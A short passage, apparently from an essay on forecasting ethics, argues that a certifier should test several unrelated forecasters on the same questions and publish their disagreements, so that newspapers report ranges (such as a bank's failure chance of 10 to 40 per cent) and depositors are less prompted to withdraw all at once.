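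Companies can publish forecasts and advertise their own scores without permission, so refusing to certify anyone would not remove the power that worries Véliz. A certifier can at least avoid concentrating that power by testing several unrelated forecasters on the same questions and publishing their disagreements. Newspapers would then have a reason to print a range instead of one company's number. Depositors who read that a bank's chance of failure is between 10 and 40 per cent have a weaker signal to withdraw their money at the same time.
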